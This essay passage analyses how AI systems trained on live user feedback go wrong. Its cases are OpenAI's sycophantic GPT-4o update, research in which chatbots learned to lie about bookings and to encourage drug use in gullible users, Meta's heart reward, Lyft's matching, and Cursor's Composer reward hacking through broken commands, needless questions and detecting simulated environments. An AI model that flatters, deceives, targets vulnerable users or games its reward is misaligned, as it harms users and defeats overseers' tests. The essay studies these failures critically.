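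OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Let the total reward for a reply be

R = (1 − w)q + wu

where q is the score from the main signal, u the predicted approval of the user and w the weight on approval. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9. The candid reply earns more as long as w is below one third. Two changes that each added 0.2 to w would be harmless separately, but together they would make flattery the better-paid answer. OpenAI's early assessment was similar: changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, and may have tipped the balance in combination.

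This failure can occur without hostile users like the ones BlenderBot 3's researchers tried to filter out, because people who rate honestly can still prefer agreement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward model learns the link between agreement and approval, so training can penalise an accurate answer that contradicts the user. Early ratings make this worse, because a user can rate praise for a business plan within seconds, long before the business fails.

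### Four reviews and one warning

| Review | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety checks | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
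| Small live comparison | Thumbs, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

The live comparison was a poor check for flattery, although it looked like the most realistic evidence. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to decide whether it was better. If flattery raised the reward in training, it would probably raise the test result too.

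Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that users in the comparison were also more likely to return to this version daily. By then the product team considered how often users returned an important measure. A chatbot that flatters people, for example by calling them geniuses, may also score well on this measure.

Accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI accepts that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

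The update felt wrong to some testers, but they had no measurements to support that impression. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI used even its measures of deception more to track progress than to block launches. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of the testers' impression. They released it, and OpenAI later called that "the wrong call".

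### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the update, showed that training on approval could produce behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by a second language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. After every round, they treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the first model on both.

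The conversations covered personal problems, travel and restaurant bookings, advice about risky activities, and politics. In the booking task, the tool always failed but the user could not see this, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved properly.

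At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give the rest sensible advice.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users from a less obvious clue. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable and their profiles mentioned red possessions, while the other users' profiles mentioned blue ones. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, it worked out whom to target during the conversation, but less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

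Most of the reviews that OpenAI used could miss harmful behaviour targeted like this. A live comparison averages over all users, and 98% of them would see nothing wrong. An expert tester who talks to the chatbot like a sensible adult might never see the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
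- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter was accurate and removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

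We can't infer from the experiments how often this happens with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. The April update was easier to detect than these chatbots because it flattered people indiscriminately.

### Training on hearts

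Meta has since published evidence from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each.

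| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that put the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery could also do the most damage.

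The safety score also fell in both versions. Users rarely reward refusals, so the heart signal sometimes penalised correct ones. Filtering out those examples made little difference, and Han and colleagues relied instead on a separate safety reward and a low weight on hearts. A low weight is a sensible control, but to choose it the developer has to know which side effects to look for. A slight increase in agreement with bad ideas would be harder to measure than the goodbyes, which were easy to count.

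The same study shows why developers are tempted to use approval to decide whether to release an update. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the hearts that real users gave, so the scores could predict before release whether a new version would be more popular. The researchers recommend combining the reward model with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

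Each training run took one to two days on 256 processors. At that speed, a day of sycophancy tests would delay an update very little, especially since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes in its two accounts:

- It would treat deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live comparisons looked good.
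- It would add tests for sycophancy and give expert testers' impressions more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would give users' long-term satisfaction more weight than their immediate reactions.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Later results on sycophancy itself are encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that sycophantic replies in early live tests were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a similar score may overstate the improvement. In October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also introduced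 tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Progress has been less steady since then. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic. Sycophancy was not among them, but the closest category, emotional reliance, rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4.

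It is harder to judge whether the new gates work, because OpenAI is not publicly known to have held back an update over its personality. OpenAI also still faces commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also continuously trained GPT-5's router, a program that chooses which model answers each question, on signals that included users' preferences.

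### Was full release necessary?

OpenAI argued in May 2025 that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. One could even argue that only a wide release could have revealed this problem, since the small group of users in the live comparison had liked the model.

That is unconvincing for the flattery, which was common enough that users complained almost immediately. A modest test would probably have found it. If the old version flattered people in 10% of replies to weak ideas and the new one in 20%, comparing about 200 replies from each would detect the difference four times out of five. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI could also have checked the many real conversations from the live comparison for flattery as well as popularity.

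OpenAI could also have released the update to a small share of users first. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users was five million people, easily enough to include the sort of users who complained that weekend. But a slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had been prepared to act on complaints while the approval figures were still good.

Developers can now do part of this without exposing anyone to the unreleased model. The method behind the June 2026 figures takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives its typical error as a factor of 1.5. The method would be well suited to detecting flattery if someone had thought to look for it, because flattery is frequent and visible in a single reply.

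The argument for wide release is stronger for harms that are rare or develop slowly. OpenAI says its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The replays also add only one reply to each conversation, so they do not show how a person changes over weeks of use. For emotional reliance with GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, a third of the rate seen after release.

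But wide release also revealed those harms slowly. The March version that OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. Since March, Altman had been receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and it did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT was the cause, but hundreds of millions of people had been using it for months before OpenAI began to look for such crises.

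## Lyft and Cursor, two services that learn from live use

OpenAI trained its April update in private, but the update still flattered users. Some researchers argue that keeping an agent away from the public for long is a mistake, because the agent could be learning from the people it is meant to serve. Much of their evidence comes from two commercial services. Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, lets the algorithm that assigns drivers to riders learn from every trip. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained its models on users' reactions several times a day.

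### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continual learning to what they call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot reach the best possible policy with the time and computing power it has, but still receives a reward after release that shows how well it is doing. A ride-hailing service qualifies because nobody can work out the ideal match for every street and minute, and each completed trip produces a fare. The definition excludes a program that plays draughts, because researchers have solved the game and more learning would not win it more matches.

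All four sources of change that Behdin and colleagues identify affect such a service. The agent's own actions do so most directly, since every match moves a driver, which changes the next set of possible matches. Under periodic retraining, performance falls until somebody decides to retrain the system, then jumps and starts falling again. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a form of learning, but they object that people choose when it happens, when the agent could discover a good moment for itself.

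They also argue that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative", in reply to the safety objection that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly and list its failures before release. The world will change anyway, they say, so a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which carries risks too.

Behdin and colleagues showed with their rusting pendulum that a fixed policy can decay, but this does not show that a changing one is safe. That depends on how each of them fails and how much warning the developer gets. Wear tends to degrade a fixed policy gradually, and the old test results remain a rough guide in the meantime. A learner with a misleading reward can get worse within hours while its score goes up. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy "to make adaptation safer than stagnation". That is a reasonable aim, but a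 developer has to show that a particular system achieves it.

Their argument also applies only where the reward "can be trusted", and they count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback. Computers record these accurately, but OpenAI presumably recorded its users' thumbs-up ratings accurately too, and training on them still contributed to flattery. The argument holds only if the service keeps improving even when an agent pursues the reward hard, which is a much stricter requirement than accurate recording.

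### What a driver is worth in Oakland at 7 am

Lyft collects ride requests for a few seconds and then matches them to drivers all at once, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). Sending each rider the nearest driver is the simplest method, but it works badly when drivers are scarce, because the nearest one may be far away and long pickups leave even fewer drivers free.

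They give an example with two drivers. Rider 1 is three minutes from driver A and two from driver B. Rider 2, who asks for a ride a minute later, is ten minutes from A and five from B. If Lyft has already sent B to rider 1, A must drive ten minutes to rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes of driving in total. If Lyft waits and sends A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, they take eight.

A trip also leaves the driver somewhere new, and this is where the learning comes in. Lyft estimates V(s), the amount that an average driver who is free at a given place and time, s, will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. The benefit of matching a driver to a rider is then

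Δ = r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, s′ the place and time at which the trip ends, d the trip's length and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later earnings.

Suppose a rider requests a $20 trip to a place where a free driver is worth $120. Two drivers are equally close to the rider. Driver A is in a busy district, where a driver is worth $150, and driver B is in a quiet one, where a driver is worth $90. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the benefit of sending A is 20 + 120 − 150 = −$10, and the benefit of sending B is 20 + 120 − 90 = $50. So Lyft sends B and keeps A for the busy district. With many riders and drivers, the software calculates the benefit, Δ, for every plausible pair and chooses the set of matches with the highest total.

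The outcome of each match then corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

α is the learning rate, which sets how far one trip can move the estimate. If a driver in Oakland takes a $45 trip to San Francisco, where a driver is worth $190, the fare and that value add up to $235, which is $10 more than the old Oakland estimate of $225. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate rises by $1 to $226. Idle drivers earn nothing, so their waiting lowers the estimate slightly every four seconds.

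Around one New Year's Eve in Miami, demand for rides rose and drivers were scarce. Lyft's estimates rose above the previous week's, then returned to about that level by the end of the week. Earlier ride-hailing systems learned from historical records and might use the same estimates for a week, so they could have missed most of the holiday's effect.

For the learning part of Lyft's system, Azagirre and colleagues used a weighted sum of factors such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types. They considered a deep neural network too opaque for such a critical system, whereas staff can plot the weighted sum on a map and check that it makes sense. As in the Oralytics trial, only the estimates change, while the reward and the learning rule stay the same. A wrong estimate typically means a longer wait or a less profitable trip. The method learns from trips that people wanted anyway, so it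 needs no random matches.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

The algorithm could learn within seconds, but Lyft took almost two years to release it. Work began in early 2020, when the pandemic had upset the usual patterns of demand, and the algorithm reached all of Lyft's markets in late 2021. The team used simulators to tune it. An early version did not account for some complications of the real market and made poor recommendations often enough to matter.

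The team couldn't tell from its imperfect simulators whether the algorithm was an improvement, so it needed a live trial. Technology companies usually split their users at random and give each half a different version. This fails for ride matching because both halves share drivers. Suppose the new algorithm would reduce the share of requests with no available driver from 10% to 8.7%. If it handled only half the riders, the drivers it moved to better places would also serve the other half. Both groups might end up at about 9.3%, and the test would show no difference.

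Lyft used a switchback experiment, which alternates two algorithms for everybody in a region, much as BCOOLER's researchers alternated by day in a building. In a simplified version of Lyft's design, the week is divided into pairs of hours, and a random draw for each pair decides which algorithm runs in the first hour and which in the second. The second week reverses every assignment, so each algorithm runs once at every hour of the week. Lyft's researchers discard data from just before and after each switch.

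One-hour periods were too short for this algorithm. It could move drivers only by giving them trips that riders had requested, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. Collecting the same number of periods therefore took more than four times as long as it would have with one-hour periods. Lyft ran the experiment for a month in all its markets.

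During the hours when Lyft used the new algorithm, the share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the algorithm would bring in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and provide millions of extra rides.

These are Lyft's own figures. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper was a current or former Lyft employee, and the revenue estimate came from internal models. However, riders had good reason to welcome more available drivers, and a matching service's revenue is a fairly good sign that people are getting rides they want.

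It is less clear how much of the gain came from continual learning. Behdin and colleagues credit the system's ability to adapt during use, but the experiment compared it with the old algorithm, which did not look ahead in this way. A forward-looking algorithm with estimates updated once a week might have produced much of the same improvement, but Lyft did not include one in the trial.

Behdin and colleagues also describe the switchbacks as a safety check. The published results cover availability, cancellations, ratings and revenue, but include no separate figures for drivers' pay or individual neighbourhoods. The formula gives less weight to trips that end where drivers earn little. Riders going to quiet suburbs could therefore wait longer when drivers are scarce, and a city-wide average could hide this.

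### A code model that needs new data every two hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. They were mainly concerned that unwanted suggestions distract programmers.

They explain their solution with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

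0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor could have left the model frozen and added a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently had one in 2022 that hid suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the model itself, because the model already had a detailed representation of the code. It used the policy gradient method, which calculates how to change the parameters θ from

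∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code and a is the suggestion. Updating the model with the formula makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. E is an average over the current model's suggestions, so once the parameters change, the old data no longer fit the formula. For example, if an update stops the model from making one kind of bad suggestion, the old rejections won't show whether users like what it does instead.

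Importance weighting can sometimes correct old data, but the results become less precise the more the current policy differs from the one that produced the data. Cursor instead released each new checkpoint to users and collected fresh reactions. A full round took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough for 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate. Behdin and colleagues point out that the rounds had to be this short because Cursor's method needs data from the current model, not because programmers' habits change every two hours.

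The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. Having fewer suggestions to ignore makes it easier to concentrate, but this does not show that the model became much better at writing code.

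A bad suggestion usually does little harm because the programmer can see it and keep typing. But acceptance only shows that the code looked useful at that moment, and the code may still contain a fault that nobody notices for weeks.

### A simulated computer and real users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage than Tab because it edits files and runs commands itself. It first learns in a controlled environment. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated coding sessions with the same kinds of tools that users have and tightly controlled internet access. Each session runs on a separate virtual machine, so if the agent deletes the wrong folder, it destroys only a copy.

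Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports them. It compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more like one another and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously than the real people did.

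Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the simulated customer. They also compared these models with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent that learns only from simulated customers may therefore serve some real ones worse than others, and its developer might not find out before release.

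Cursor responded by adding live learning after the simulated training. In each round, it collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from people using the current version of Composer. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests whether the new version does worse on any tasks. If the results are good, it releases the new version through Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. Each round takes about five hours.

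| | Lyft's matching | Cursor Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Riders and drivers in every market | Tab users | People who use Auto |
| Time from use to update | Seconds | 1.5 to 2 hours | About five hours |
| Published test for each update | None | None | Regression tests |
| Usual cost of an error | A longer wait | A distracting suggestion | Faulty changes to code |

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by splitting users into groups. Such a split is more reasonable than it would have been for Lyft, because one programmer's use of a model doesn't take it away from another. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster.

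These figures also come from the company itself, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The quality gains are modest, but a busy service could measure them quickly. If 80% of edits had previously stayed in the code, a test with about 7,300 independent edits in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.28% relative rise. Cursor doesn't compare live training with the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the results don't show that the gains required real users.

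### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's live training produced at least two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer wrote an invalid tool command. Composer learned to write broken commands deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not lower its reward.

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken command gets 0, so it scores better than the attempt. For the same reason, Tab learned to keep quiet when it was unsure. Cursor wanted that from Tab, but a broken command doesn't help a user who has asked Composer to fix a bug. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

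In the second case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

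Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. A cheating agent in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

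Neither of their examples supports this very well. Users probably found the broken commands annoying, but Cursor was discarding those examples. In the second case, users' reactions did not stop the reward from favouring needless questions, and according to the post, monitoring revealed the problem. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt whenever reward hacking is possible. People may even reward cheating they can't detect, as the simulated customers did when a chatbot falsely told them it had made their booking.

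Simulators can expose cheating too. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the agent used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct part of an outside library. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor's staff find these tricks, which didn't affect any customers. Careful monitoring seems to matter more than whether the agent is in a simulator or in public use.

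A remark by Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, gives better support for live learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Its behaviour in simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves with users. The same problem weakens Cursor's testing before release. The company runs its main test, CursorBench, on the same computing platform as the simulated training, so an agent that recognised the platform might behave differently in the test.

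### Harms that take longer than five hours

CursorBench is more realistic than many public tests. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers. The median task involves 181 changed lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two common public tests, and the instructions are much vaguer. Other tests check whether the agent follows instructions, copes with interruptions, avoids unwanted edits and writes readable code. These should catch a checkpoint that has suddenly become worse at ordinary programming.

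They would usually miss a rare fault, such as a security hole that an update adds to one task in 10,000. Users wouldn't report the problem within five hours either, because insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it.

Small losses could also add up across updates, as they could with Fibresolve. They could add up much faster here because a five-hour cycle allows 33 releases a week. If the company ignores any drop smaller than 0.2 points and doesn't also compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version, the model could lose more than six points in a week.

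Other damage builds up in users' own code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters' code was about 9% more complex, even after the researchers adjusted for its size, and greater complexity slowed later development. The study covers Cursor use in general, so it is not evidence against live training, but it describes a harm that Cursor's measures would miss. An overcomplicated edit can stay in the code for months and count as a success, and nobody sends a dissatisfied message until they have to change it.

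Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect this to take longer as agents do more work in the background. Updates should then be slower, but the feedback should be more informative because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They also want to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would help with unusual code but mean testing many more versions. BlenderBot 3 had screening for hostile users, but neither this post nor the one on Tab describes anything similar.

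A developer could reduce most of these risks without giving up live data. It could train a new checkpoint every five hours but release it only to a small group of volunteers, and wait several weeks before making any version the default. Security specialists could inspect a sample of the edits during that time. The volunteers would supply the fresh data that the policy gradient needs, but less of it, so learning would be slower. The wait would make little sense for Lyft, since an estimate for New Year's Eve is useless three weeks later.

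Cursor has also relied more on simulation. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In December 2026, Cursor's *Composer* page still listed Composer 2.5 and featured the post on live training. SpaceX had bought the company in August, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

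In July, Cursor announced Grok 4.5, a general model for work that includes finance and law, trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of programmers working with agents. If those records contain a bad habit that Composer learned from live rewards, Grok 4.5 could learn it too, and restoring an old checkpoint of Composer would not remove it from Grok 4.5.

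## Language-model agents that keep learning after release

Cursor's Composer changes only when the company releases a new checkpoint, which it can do as often as every five hours. An agent built on a language model can also change between releases, without its developer deciding that it should. Some of these changes already happen in everyday products, while others still happen only in research.

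### Where an agent keeps what it learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents that keep learning after release by where they store what they learn. The simplest place is the conversation. A model can take into account everything in its context window, the text it reads at once, so a correction in the third message affects the answer to the tenth. An agent can also write to a store that outlasts the conversation, such as a chatbot's memory of its user or a coding agent's notes on a project. Finally, experience can change the model's weights (its parameters).

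| Where the lesson is kept | How long it lasts | Use in late 2026 | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the conversation ends | Nearly all chatbots and agents | Start a new conversation |
| Stored notes | Until somebody deletes them | Common in chatbots and coding agents | Delete the note |
| The model's weights | Until further training changes them | Mostly research | Restore an old checkpoint |

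Cursor's products are a partial exception to the last row. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and no major developer appears to have done so since.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that notes will never be enough for an agent to do a whole job. If a student tries the saxophone for the first time and writes down what she learned for another beginner, who does the same for the next, no student will play well on a first attempt, however many have gone before. Two experiments from 2026 provide a rough test of this argument by comparing notes with changes to the weights.

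### Online Experiential Learning

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, start from two practical problems. A developer usually can't train a model inside its customers' systems, and those systems rarely return a reward. They return text, such as an error message. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, therefore designed a loop that needs only records of what happened:

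1. The model works on the user's side and saves a record of each task.
2. On the developer's side, the same model reads the records one after another and writes down general lessons.
3. The developer trains the model to act without the lessons as it would act with them.
4. The new version goes back to the users and collects better records.

The third step uses two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen and has the lessons in its prompt. The student sees only the task, and training reduces

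L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t D( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) ) ]

where x is the task so far, e the lessons and y the student's reply, which is |y| tokens long. At each token t, D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of π_θ ln(π_θ/π_teacher) over the possible next tokens.

Suppose a player in a grid game stands next to a square marked H, which is a hole. The student, which isn't given the lesson "H ends the game", assigns a 50% probability to stepping on it. The teacher, which is given the lesson, assigns 10%. If there is only one other move, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. D falls to zero when the student also assigns 10% without being given the lesson.

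Dong and colleagues tested the method on two such games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target and can easily get it stuck against a wall. The models had not trained on the test maps.

| | No experience | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, model with 4 billion parameters | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
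| Frozen Lake, model with 1.7 billion parameters | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the notes alone, which is more than one would expect from Patel's analogy of the saxophone students. But notes fill the context window, and the gains from adding more of them levelled off. Moving the lessons into the weights freed that space, and the model kept improving with further rounds. By the third round on Frozen Lake, its replies were also about 30% shorter.

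The quality of the lessons mattered. When the researchers replaced the lessons with raw game records, the Sokoban score after training was 7.8%, hardly better than with no experience. The small model also benefited less from a larger model's lessons than from its own, perhaps because the larger model's lessons described strategies it could not carry out.

These are tiny games, and the Sokoban model still failed almost four times in five. A game also records accurately that the player fell into a hole, whereas a customer may not notice a mistake for months. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games. A service that handles 1,000 tasks a day would collect that many in about 1.3 or 6.4 days, so the method could be quick even for a small business.

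The loop has no release gate. The researchers always sent the final checkpoint of each round straight back to the game. They checked that the small model kept most of its general ability to follow instructions, but that check doesn't show whether it still refuses harmful requests. A person or another model could conveniently review the written lessons before step 3. After that step, deleting a bad lesson no longer removes its effect.

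### CLaaS

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", updates the weights while the agent is working. A company connects its agent to the CLaaS server as it would to any language model. The server answers the agent's requests and stores each exchange, with a reward, in a buffer. Meanwhile, a second processor draws random batches from the buffer and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. The server loads each new adapter version without stopping.

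Real events happen only once, so the system reuses each exchange for several updates. This saves data, but the exchanges go out of date as the policy changes, a problem that Cursor avoided by collecting fresh reactions. CLaaS corrects for this with importance weights, limits how much any one exchange can change the policy, and discards exchanges after a set number of updates. With one of the training methods, results improved as the number of updates rose to 25, but training collapsed at 50.

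In the test, the model had to obey a set of complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its approach as the first model improved. The untrained model obeyed the rules 27.2% of the time against this attacker. It then went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

| Method | Success over all five groups at the end | Success on groups not yet met | Loss on earlier groups |
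|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| Best weight updates | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

This result supports Patel. Putting past examples in the prompt did not help, while changing the weights nearly tripled the success rate. The middle column is the fairer guide to performance in new situations because the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on.

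The experiment also shows that learning after release can make an agent safer. The agent became much better at resisting manipulation after a hundred conversations, whereas yearly retraining would have brought that improvement much too late. However, an automatic checker supplied a correct reward every time. If the manipulators had supplied the reward, a hundred conversations might have done comparable damage. A live service with the wrong setting for reuse could also have loaded the collapsed version, because the basic loop does not test an adapter before loading it.

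### LiSA, a fixed model with changing rules

A more cautious design does not change the model's weights. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with a guardrail, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's next action. The right decision often depends on local customs. For example, an employee may share a meeting time with anyone in the office, but not a client's insurance details. No developer can list every such custom before release, so LiSA learns them from users' reports of mistakes.

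The system turns reports into written rules and adds relevant ones to the guardrail's prompt. A rule based on one report might be wrong, so LiSA counts how many later cases support it (s) and how many contradict it (c). It treats the rule's accuracy as an unknown number with the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

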